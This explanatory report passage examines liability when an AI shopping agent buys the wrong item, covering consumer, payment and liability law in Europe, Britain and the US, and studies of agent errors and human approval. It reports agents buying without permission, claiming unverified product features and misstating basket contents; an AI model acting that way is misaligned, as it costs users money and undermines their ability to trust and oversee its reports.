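| B: the screen omits the voltage | Probably | As in Case A, with a stronger claim if the shop also omitted the voltage |
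| C: the merchant takes €430 instead of €380 | Yes, at €380 | She can keep the machine and reclaim €50, or withdraw |
| D: the shop is a fake | No, once she cancels the sale for fraud | She can reclaim €380 from the fraudster, if anyone can find them |

For ordinary goods, Cases A and B have almost the same outcome, because the right to withdraw does not depend on what the screen showed. Maya's bank would refuse both claims, but she can recover nearly all her money from the shop. What the screen showed matters far more for the hotel booking. If it had said only "Lisbon, three nights, €380", Maya could argue that she never agreed to July, while the hotel would rely on the dates it had given her agent.

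In Case D, Maya's clearest right comes from contract law, but it would get her the least money, so she would do better to ask her card issuer for a chargeback.

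## Can the loss be passed to the company that supplied the agent?

A user may be able to pass the loss to the agent's provider in Europe, but doing so is much harder in the United States. Providers' terms tend to make the user responsible for whatever the agent buys. European consumer law can override such terms, and a court could then order the provider to pay for its agent's mistake, perhaps with a deduction if the user approved the purchase carelessly. As of early December 2026, however, no court or tribunal appears to have ordered an agent provider to compensate a user for a mistaken purchase. Some providers may have settled privately or paid refunds out of goodwill, which would leave no public record.

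In Case A, where the screen showed the wrong voltage, the provider is the obvious company to blame because only its agent made a mistake. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, and the bank paid what Maya approved.

### What users agree to

OpenAI updated its terms on the day it launched ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users of dots "responsible for transactions made on your behalf". Users must give the agent suitable guidance on purchases, set limits, review its actions, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. The wallet also has its own terms.

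If Maya has to raise errors with the bank, she could end up back where she started, because the bank will refer her to the shop and the shop will blame her agent. Neither has any reason to investigate why the agent ignored her request for 220 volts.

OpenAI's general terms limit what she could recover if she sued. According to *Limitation of Liability* by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, they exclude indirect losses and cap OpenAI's liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. An American who has paid $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus for a year could recover at most $240 for a $380 coffee machine. A Pro subscriber who has paid $100 a month for a year would have a cap of $1,200, which would cover the coffee machine but not a family holiday. ConductAtlas counts similar clauses on 287 of 352 platforms.

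According to ConductAtlas, the terms also send most disputes to binding arbitration and waive class actions, although a new user can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account. The class-action waiver may matter more than the cap. If one software fault cost 10,000 users $380 each, a lawyer would take the combined $3.8 million claim, but hardly any users would arbitrate alone. American arbitration clauses usually leave small-claims courts open, which are a more realistic place for a $380 claim.

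Other large providers have used similar caps but not always arbitration. Google's general terms for American users, as revised in 2024, set the minimum cap at $200 and sent disputes to courts in California. In 2021, Amazon replaced its consumer arbitration clause with one that sent disputes to courts in Washington State. Under either company's terms, a user still has to overcome a broad limit on liability to recover the price of a bad purchase.

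### Do those terms hold in Europe?

A user probably cannot pass the full loss to the company that supplied the agent. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, however, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to her disadvantage. The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a business performs its contract badly and those that force her into arbitration outside the ordinary legal rules. OpenAI has separate terms of use for Europe, so the $100 cap may not apply to a European user.

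A clause that makes the user responsible for her agent's transactions could mean only that she must pay the shop, which contract law generally requires anyway, or it could mean that the provider owes her nothing when the agent ignores her instructions. If the wording is ambiguous, the directive requires courts to choose the meaning that favours the consumer, so Maya can accept that she owes the shop €380 and still claim it from the provider.

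The provider's best reply is that it promised only an agent that prepares orders for the user to review. Courts cannot assess the fairness of terms that define the main subject of a contract, as long as those terms are clear. But a court would probably treat a sweeping exclusion as a term that excludes liability for performing the service badly, rather than one that describes the service.

Maya also needs a legal basis for claiming money from the provider. The EU's Digital Content Directive (2019/770) requires a digital service to match its contract and to perform as consumers can reasonably expect, taking the provider's advertising into account. It covers services that people pay for and many that they receive in exchange for personal data. For a continuous service such as a subscription, the provider has to prove that the service met these requirements during the period in question.

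The provider could argue that choosing the wrong voltage once doesn't make its agent below standard, because everyone knows AI agents make mistakes and one error in hundreds of purchases is normal. Maya could answer that she gave a specific requirement that anyone can check, and that the product page stated the voltage. Her answer seems stronger than it would be if she had only asked for "a good espresso machine". The provider's argument would also be harder to make if it had advertised the agent as a reliable shopper.

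If Maya wins on that point, the directive entitles her to have the service put right. If that fails, she can get a price reduction or, if the defect is more than minor, end the contract. A reduction on a €20 subscription won't cover a €380 machine, so she also needs damages, which the directive leaves to national law. German law, for example, presumes that a business in breach of contract was at fault unless it proves otherwise.

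The user's consent defeats a claim against the bank regardless of how carefully she read the approval screen. In a claim for damages against the supplier, however, many national courts can reduce the award in proportion to her own carelessness. If a court found her one quarter to blame for a €380 loss, she would receive €285.

She must also take reasonable steps to limit her loss. She can withdraw from the sale of the espresso machine, so a court is unlikely to award her the full price if she never sends it back. Her claim against the provider is therefore worth about €15 for the cost of posting the machine back, and up to €380 for the non-refundable Lisbon hotel that her agent booked for the wrong month.

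The British rules are in the Consumer Rights Act 2015, and the result may depend on whether a court treats the agent as digital content or as a service. Paid-for digital content must be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described, however careful the supplier was. A service provider has to use only reasonable care and skill, so it could defend itself by showing that it had tested the agent properly. An agent that runs on the provider's computers and acts over several weeks looks more like a service, though the Act was not written with such a product in mind.

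In both categories, a provider cannot contract out of the basic duty. For a service, it also cannot limit its liability to less than the price the consumer paid, and any higher cap must be fair. British law treats a consumer arbitration clause as automatically unfair for claims of £5,000 or less, so Maya could take a £380 dispute to the small-claims court.

### Why product liability does not cover the price

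The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and does not require the injured person to prove negligence. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Under its recitals, pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability, and paying €380 for an unsuitable machine is a pure economic loss.

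The answer could change if Maya plugs the machine in, the heating element overheats and the fire ruins a €600 kitchen worktop. That is damage to property, and the new directive has dropped the old €500 threshold for such claims. Maya would have to show that the agent lacked the safety people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the fire. The provider would point to the voltage on the machine's label, and a court can reduce or refuse compensation if her own fault contributed to the damage.

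The ruined machine might also count as damaged property, since the allegedly defective product is the software. A court would probably resist this reading, because the customer could have returned the machine instead of plugging it in.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over an AI system by allowing courts to order disclosure of evidence and, in some cases, to presume that a defendant's fault caused the system's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October. The withdrawal makes little difference to Maya, because the disclosure rules concerned high-risk systems, which shopping agents generally are not, and she would still have had to prove that the provider was at fault.

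### Suing a provider in the United States

Purely financial losses are also hard to recover under American law. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in an analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), says that claimants could allege defective design, inadequate safeguards or a failure to warn users about an agent's limits. Florida's attorney general has made this kind of argument against OpenAI. But in most states the *economic loss rule* prevents buyers from using product liability or negligence to recover money lost on a disappointing product. An agent's user would therefore have to claim under the contract, which caps the supplier's liability.

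California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. The law does not create a new right to sue, and a provider can still argue that the user caused her own loss by approving the order.

A more ambitious argument is that the provider is the user's legal agent and must therefore follow her instructions. A court let a related theory proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, accepting that the tool could function as an agent of the employers using it. But that case concerns discrimination, and the claimants are the applicants rather than Workday's customers. The provider of a shopping agent would argue that its terms promise only software.

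In the best-known court case over a shopping agent, a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's agent in March 2026 from logging into users' Amazon accounts, because Amazon had not agreed to it even though the users had. The case went on to an appeals court, which may decide where agents can shop but will not settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

State laws against deceptive business practices may help a user more than any of these theories if the provider advertised more than the agent could do. The user would need to point to a specific misleading statement, because a general promise to make shopping easier is unlikely to be enough.

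### What the Air Canada chatbot case decided

People who expect companies to be held responsible for their AI often cite *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. But Air Canada did not give the discount after travel, and refused to refund the difference.

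Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded damages of about C$650, plus interest and fees.

However, that chatbot worked for the seller and misinformed the buyer about the seller's own policy, whereas Maya's agent works for the buyer. The decision therefore supports a claim against a shop whose chatbot wrongly told her agent that a machine runs on 220 volts, but it does not make the shop liable for her own agent's mistakes.

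The Moffatt decision offers somewhat better support against the agent provider if the agent told Maya something false. The chatbot's answer to Moffatt included a link to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal did not think he had to check one part of the airline's website against another. Maya could argue that her case is similar if the agent wrote "I found a 220-volt machine" in the chat and then showed her a screen that listed 110, because both statements came from the same company and she believed the first.

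But the correct voltage was on the screen she approved, not behind a link. Air Canada also did not submit the relevant part of its contract as evidence, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a clause like OpenAI's would have protected it. A small-claims decision from Canada does not bind courts anywhere else.

### Is the provider a payment firm?

An agent provider's liability also depends on how the agent pays. The law firm Ashurst asks in *AI Powered Payment Agents* whether a provider will need authorisation as a payment initiation service once agents move from cards to direct payments from bank accounts. The provider probably will for those payments, because using a language model to start a transfer does not obviously change the requirement.

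A card wallet is less likely to qualify, because the shop's side submits the charge. PSD2 exempts firms that only give technical support to payment services and never hold the money, and a token wallet can plausibly claim that exemption. If users keep a balance with the provider, the provider would probably need a different licence to hold their funds.

Suppose Maya approves one €380 bank transfer, and a fault in a licensed provider's software sends it twice. She never consented to the second transfer, so Article 73 requires her bank to refund it and lets the bank then recover the money from the provider if the provider is responsible. Maya does not have to sue the provider or work out which company was at fault.

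Article 90 does much the same when a payment started through such a firm goes missing, arrives late or goes through incorrectly.

Neither article covers the wrong voltage, because the payment was authorised and went through correctly, and choosing the machine was not part of the payment service. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, writes that payment initiation firms would remain responsible for what their AI systems do. That is right for the payment, but one company can act as both a strictly regulated payment firm and a lightly regulated shopping assistant within the same app.

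Banks might also make providers pay by contract, and Freshfields suggests that they consider sharing risk with agent developers this way while the rules are uncertain. Such a contract would determine which company bears the cost of a refund, but it would not entitle Maya to a refund that the bank did not already owe her. It also could not take away any claim she has against the provider because, as Frankfurt Kurnit points out, contracts between businesses do not bind consumers.

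### The British regulator's guidance

On 24 November 2026, Britain's main financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published its expectations for companies building AI agents. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Some agents will need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as their makers add features. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting, for example by moving money or arranging a loan.

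A company cannot avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament decides which activities require it. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, credit broking, financial advice and financial promotions among the activities that may require authorisation. A company whose agent finds an espresso machine and leaves Maya to pay may therefore not need it, but might if the agent also arranges for her to pay in instalments. The FCA has said it will intervene against unauthorised services if necessary.

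Banks remain responsible for AI systems they buy from other companies. The FCA also asks them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, or from a wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. A cautious bank could refuse such payments.

Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA describes approving each transaction and setting limits in advance as two ways for consumers to control an agent, and encourages them to find out what protection they would have if something went wrong. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when protection depends on the payment method and on how a court would classify the agent. The guidance does not settle who pays for a mistaken purchase. In March, the FCA said it would consider whether agent payments need new rules, according to Payment Expert (2026). It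 now plans a "policy sprint" with firms and policymakers but has not set a date.

Authorisation could still help a British user, because she could take a complaint about the provider's regulated services to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The service is free for consumers and decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. An ombudsman could ask to see the chat as well as the approval. The provider might object, perhaps correctly, that choosing a machine is not a regulated service.

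### What Maya could claim from the provider

The table assumes that Maya lives in the euro area and acts promptly, and that a court would not enforce a term excluding the provider's liability.

| Case | Her argument against the provider | What she could reasonably expect |
|---|---|---|
| A: the screen shows 110 volts | The agent ignored a clear instruction | Return postage, perhaps reduced because she missed the error |
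| B: the screen omits the voltage | The same, and the screen hid the error | Return postage, probably in full |
| C: the merchant takes €430 instead of €380 | None, unless the provider's software caused the overcharge | Nothing; the merchant or bank owes her the €50 |
| D: the shop is a fake | A competent agent would have recognised the fake | Up to €380, less anything she recovers by chargeback |

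Her claim is strongest on the merits in Case B, because the provider designed both the agent and the screen. It can hardly blame her for failing to notice a voltage that the screen did not show. If the purchase was the hotel room and the screen left out the dates, she could use the same argument to recover the full €380.

In Case D, the outcome depends on how convincing the fake shop was. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British defence and security institute, warns that fraudsters no longer need to fool people if they can fool the AI that people ask for help. A provider that let its agent buy from a week-old website with no address would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care. If the fraudster had copied a real shop so well that a careful human would also have bought from it, Maya would probably lose this claim. Either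 way, she should start with the chargeback, which does not require her to prove anything about how the agent works.

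## How often do agents err, and do people notice before they approve?

AI agents seldom exceed a stated budget, but they more often get details wrong that need looking up, such as an espresso machine's voltage. People miss many of these mistakes. In experiments published in 2026, people checking an agent's requests approved between 24% and 86% of the bad ones.

These figures affect Maya's claim against the agent provider. A court can reduce her damages if she was careless, but it is harder to call her careless if most people would have missed the same error.

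### What do agents get wrong?

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed an agent eight products of one type, such as staplers or washing machines. When the instruction named a budget, colour or brand, the newest models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, made almost no mistakes.

The agents did worse when nobody told them what to compare. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one instead had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials. All the models were also more likely to choose products in the top row. An approval screen would not reveal any of these mistakes, because it shows the product the agent chose and not the better one.

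The mock shop displayed everything on one page, so its task was simpler than finding the right voltage. Agents have more trouble with product details in benchmarks where they have to search. *ShoppingBench* (2025) examined 60 failed attempts by GPT-4.1 and found that missing or mismatched product attributes were the most common cause. Agents that looked at product details more often also did better.

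*Shopping Companion* (2026) analysed 69 failed attempts by GPT-5. In 27 of them (39%), the agent claimed that a product had a feature, such as being safe for pets, without confirming it on the product page, usually guessing from the product's title instead. In eight others, it invented or mixed up specifications, prices or product numbers. Maya's agent could easily make the first kind of mistake by assuming that a product titled "European-style espresso machine" runs on 220 volts.

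Agents can even get a stated limit wrong in these longer tasks. *AgenticShop* (2026) found that agents described products as within budget when the real price was over it. In *ShopSimulator* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4's most common error when selecting products was violating an explicit requirement.

The 39% is a share of failures, not of all purchases. A benchmark can also mark a good choice as a failure because it isn't the expected product. *EComAgentBench* (2026) allows for this by accepting any product that meets every requirement. It rechecked 17 cases in which the automatic grader had accepted an unexpected product recommended by GPT-5.4, and all 17 products were valid alternatives.

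An overall success rate also doesn't show what went wrong. If the agent forgets an item, the user has to place another order, but if it adds an unwanted one, she pays for it straight away. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) therefore scores missing and extra items separately, and counts a basket as exact only if every item and quantity matches.

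Small error rates add up over a long task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) assumed in *When Should Users Check?* that an agent filling a basket gets each step right 87.5% of the time, a figure based on trial runs with agents available in 2025. At that rate, the agent would complete eight steps without a mistake only about 34% of the time (0.875⁸). At 99% per step, it would do so 92% of the time.

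Developers have since released stronger models than all of these, so the older error rates probably overstate how often today's agents choose the wrong product. Allouah and colleagues found that each new generation of models made fewer mistakes.

### Buying without enough evidence

A more capable agent can still buy something when it should have asked first. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) gave 16 models written scenarios about buying clothes and booking hotels. The models included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than most of those above. Fifteen people played the customers and chose how much the agent could do without checking with them.

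When the person would not have allowed an automatic purchase, the models bought anyway 39% to 87% of the time, with GPT-5.5 at 51%. But the models almost never bought when the price was 20% above a stated limit, which fits the mock shop results.

The models were much less reliable when product information was missing or contradictory. In 60% of the purchases they made anyway, the model had itself marked the information as missing or contradictory. For example, an agent might record that a shop does not state an espresso machine's voltage and still order the machine.

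These rates depend partly on the instructions, which told the models that the user did not want to be disturbed unless necessary. The 15 people also disagreed a lot about when an agent should ask. Even when the product fitted well, was returnable and normally priced, they did not allow an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgments.

### Do people catch the mistakes?

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to supervise a web-browsing agent. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping basket, and eight of the nine completed attempts succeeded. In the ninth, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but there were only two.

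A harder task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it instead. Only three participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer.

In a second study, participants who were asked to judge an agent's finished work often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. Maya could make the same mistake if the agent told her it had compared six shops and read the reviews, since a sensible search can still end with a 110-volt machine.

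*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people on simulated everyday tasks, including payments and travel bookings. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now far out of date, but the results about people are still useful. In one task, the user wanted two currency exchanges, but the agent's plan combined them in one step, so the agent always missed one. Among people who could not edit this plan, 80% to 89% trusted it.

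Reviewing each step helped with some tasks. When the agent booked a trip to Japan on its own, it got the booking right 6% of the time. It usually failed because it chose an itinerary that did not match the request. When people approved or corrected each step, the success rate rose to 23%. But people also introduced mistakes. The agent set an alarm correctly 95% of the time by itself, and only 75% of the time after people had edited its plan.

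*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which nobody had requested. The 34 people who were asked to approve each action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. For example, 35% of them approved a $12 travel insurance policy and 32% approved a $25 airport lounge pass.

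Some of them may have noticed the insurance and wanted it, so these figures do not measure inattention alone. Whether they noticed may not matter much for liability, because the record would show the same approval either way.

Supervising an agent can also narrow what people look at. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had 22 people complete some tasks themselves and watch recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing others. The websites contained 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as boxes ticked in advance and hidden terms. People watching the agent avoided ten of these designs more often than people working alone, four equally often and two less often, according to the results table. (The paper's text counts 14 improvements.)

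Much of that improvement came from stopping the agent whenever it did something unexpected. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had selected. One admitted not seeing the others. Another later realised that the agent might have chosen a smaller trash bag, which the participant would not have picked. Without an agent, Maya would probably have seen 220-volt machines next to the 110-volt one and might have noticed the difference.

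People are not good at telling when they have checked enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often in ways that would not have exposed the fault. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of faults they found varied a lot.

### What happens after fifty prompts?

Decades of using software have trained people to click through requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) cite research from 2010 to 2013 which found that few users paid attention to the permissions software requested during installation, and that people accepted consent boxes out of habit if they resembled familiar ones. It also found that some designs of security warning worked much better than others.

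The largest recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which can ask for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence that users miss mistakes, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

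Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Habit may not explain the whole drop, since people who approve everything quickly are probably more likely to reach 50 requests. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% is low for commands that were meant to look dangerous.

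About 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue".

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit rather than trust. This is a problem for Forestell's idea that an agent could offer to stop asking after its user has approved a thousand purchases, because the user may have stopped reading the requests long before then.

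*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request did not make the action's effects clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain almost anything. Maya has a similar problem in Case B, where "espresso machine" is accurate but leaves out what she needs to know.

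### How far does coding resemble shopping?

Shoppers probably tire of approvals more slowly than programmers. A programmer may get dozens or hundreds of requests a day, many for commands that are hard to read, while most people buy only a few things a week and understand a price. In the study by Tang and colleagues, participants almost always checked the agent's action when it explicitly asked them, for instance before placing an order.

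People also object more often when an agent asks what they want than when it asks whether it may continue. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of proposed plans. Some users who reject a plan presumably want a better one and haven't noticed a mistake. Still, a purchase is more like a plan than a permission request, because the buyer usually has an opinion about it.

The participants in Yan's study were not programmers, and those who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Shopping may become more like coding as agents take over routine purchases. Someone who has approved the same grocery order every week for months will have little reason to read the list, and could miss that the agent has ordered 12 bags of coffee instead of one.

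### Which screens help?

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen to judge 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent attached a file built from the raw invoices.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
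|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the instruction first and a sentence on the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging it seemed to help further, but that difference could be due to chance. The better screens also made people slightly more likely to reject a good request, so some of the gain may come from people being more suspicious in general.

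For Maya, the equivalent would be a screen that showed "You asked for: 220 volts" directly above "This machine: 110 volts", which would make the mistake in Case A much easier to see. In Case B, repeating her request would help less unless the screen also gave the machine's voltage, though it might prompt her to look it up.

The experiment did not test an outright warning that a request broke the instructions. Such a warning could work better, but something has to detect the mismatch first. If the agent has misidentified the machine as a 220-volt model, the same error will affect both its choice and its warning.

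Shoppers would probably do worse than these volunteers, who had good reason to be suspicious because half the requests they saw were bad. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and 86% approved it. The tasks were different, but rare mistakes are generally harder to spot, and mistakes become rarer as agents improve.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. People recognised 65% of wrong answers with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, but only 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps. The designs were tested on different questions, so the comparison is rough. In a third study with 12 people, a screen based on the checklist helped them find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

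Fewer approval requests do not necessarily make people more careful. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. But 61% of those who then saw the request for travel insurance approved it, compared with 35% of people who had to approve everything. The groups were not perfectly comparable, because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules. Most participants had also set the spending rule to "ask", so they still had to decide on each purchase when the request appeared.

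Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise agents that made mistakes, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item. Checking at selected points instead of only at the end cut the time for shopping tasks by 17%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Most of the benefit came from catching early mistakes before the agent built on them. The study measured time, so it doesn't establish that people caught more mistakes.

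An agent could also ask the user only when it lacks evidence. Shimizu and colleagues added a second model that checked whether the product information answered the user's concern and, if not, asked the user. This stopped every purchase based on missing or conflicting information, with 181 questions, compared with 657 when the agent asked every time. The scenarios made the gaps fairly obvious, so the check would probably miss some gaps on real shop pages.

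None of these experiments had participants spend their own money. He and colleagues came closest to giving them a financial stake, paying a £0.05 bonus for each good plan or correct result. Maya might read more carefully with €380 at stake, or less carefully at home, where no researcher is recording her answers.

Careful reading also takes time that a small purchase may not justify. Suppose an agent gets two purchases in 100 wrong, and people perform as they did with the first and last screens in the table. Using the better screen for all 100 purchases would take about 28 minutes longer and catch about 0.6 more mistakes. If each mistake costs €15 in return postage, the extra reading saves about €9. If each is a non-refundable €380 hotel booking, it saves about €234. Approving returnable goods quickly can therefore be sensible, but the habit becomes expensive when a non-refundable booking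 appears on the same kind of screen.

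## Does the approve button turn users into moral crumple zones?

The approve button can turn a user into a moral crumple zone if the screen hides what is wrong with a purchase and the company that supplied the agent avoids paying because she approved it. The risk is greatest for purchases she cannot return. The term fits poorly if she overlooks a clearly displayed error on goods she can return.

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the system's reputation. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, adapted the term from car design, where a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

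### Three Mile Island, Air France and Uber

In 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water while clearing a clogged pipe. The reactor shut down and backup systems started, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge for this, and the readings the operators relied on suggested there was too much water, so the operators switched off the remaining emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted.

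Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators did make it worse. But the pipe had caused trouble for weeks while managers kept the reactor running, and other people had designed the control room that misled the operators.

Elish's aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning, which came back on each time a pilot began to correct the angle. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on that model.

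Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, the pilots had enough information to save the aircraft. Elish argues that automation had left them badly prepared to use it, because two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring systems rather than flying by hand.

Aviation rules encourage people to blame the pilot. American law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. An agent provider makes a similar argument when it claims that it promised only to prepare orders for the user to review, since the user would then be responsible for any mistake the review missed.

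A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, but within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. Blame fell on the manufacturer, partly because the technicians could not have noticed the fault and partly because investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about it. People therefore seem most likely to be blamed unfairly when they had some control, but not much.

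### Do Maya's four cases fit?

Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and doesn't propose a formal test. But the accidents suggest four conditions that we can apply to Maya's espresso machine.

| Condition | A: the screen shows 110 volts | B: the screen omits the voltage | C: the merchant takes €430 instead of €380 | D: the shop is a fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has little real control | Partly; she can only accept or refuse | Partly, and nothing prompts her to refuse | Yes; the error comes after her approval | Partly; she can refuse, but the agent found the shop |
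| She has too little information or time | No | Yes | Yes; she cannot see the later charge | Usually |
| Others hold her responsible | Yes | Yes, if they see only her approval | No | Often |
| Her approval shields the agent provider | Partly | Yes, if nobody can prove what the screen showed | No; the merchant made the error | Not much; the provider can blame the fraudster |

Case B best fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, and it resembles Three Mile Island. Maya made the wrong decision because the display left out the voltage, the one fact she needed. The shop's signed record could still make it look as if she ignored it.

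Case A is closer to Air France. The information was available, but Maya may have approved 300 earlier purchases on the same screen without finding a mistake. The comparison is limited, though, because the pilots had about four minutes and a cockpit full of alarms, while Maya could have taken all evening.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) suggest that it may be legitimate to hold a human responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Maya has all four in Case A. She can refuse, the voltage is on the screen, she knows which voltage she needs, and nobody is rushing her. In Case B she lacks the information, so plenty of time does not help.

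She also has less power than it seems, because a screen with only "approve" and "cancel" lets her stop a purchase but not compare it with others. *Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on human oversight in safety-critical work, warns that restricting what overseers can do weakens their moral responsibility and, in extreme cases, makes them scapegoats. But a shopper can still close the app and buy the machine herself, while the operators at Three Mile Island had no comparable alternative.

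Case D depends on how the agent presents the shop. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind's researchers expect attackers to design benign-looking summaries that exploit people's tendency to trust automated systems. If Maya sees only such a summary, it is unfair to fault her for not recognising a fake website she never visited.

### Does her click really protect the provider?

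In the United States, the provider would often owe no more if the user had never clicked "approve", because OpenAI's cap on liability applies with or without an approval. In those cases the contract protects the provider, and the click mainly makes the result look fair.

In Europe, the user's approval can matter more, because a court may reduce her damages if she was careless. A one-quarter reduction saves the provider €95 on the non-refundable Lisbon hotel, but less than €4 on the return postage in Case A.

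The user's approval click may protect a provider's reputation more than its finances. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments on how people assign blame for harm involving AI. When the researchers added the developer to the story, participants held it causally responsible and gave the human user lower ratings, while their judgments of the AI hardly changed. People are therefore willing to blame a developer if they can see what it did. A dispute file that contains Maya's approval and the shop's order, but not her chat with the agent, omits the developer's role.

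### Taking the blame and paying the bill

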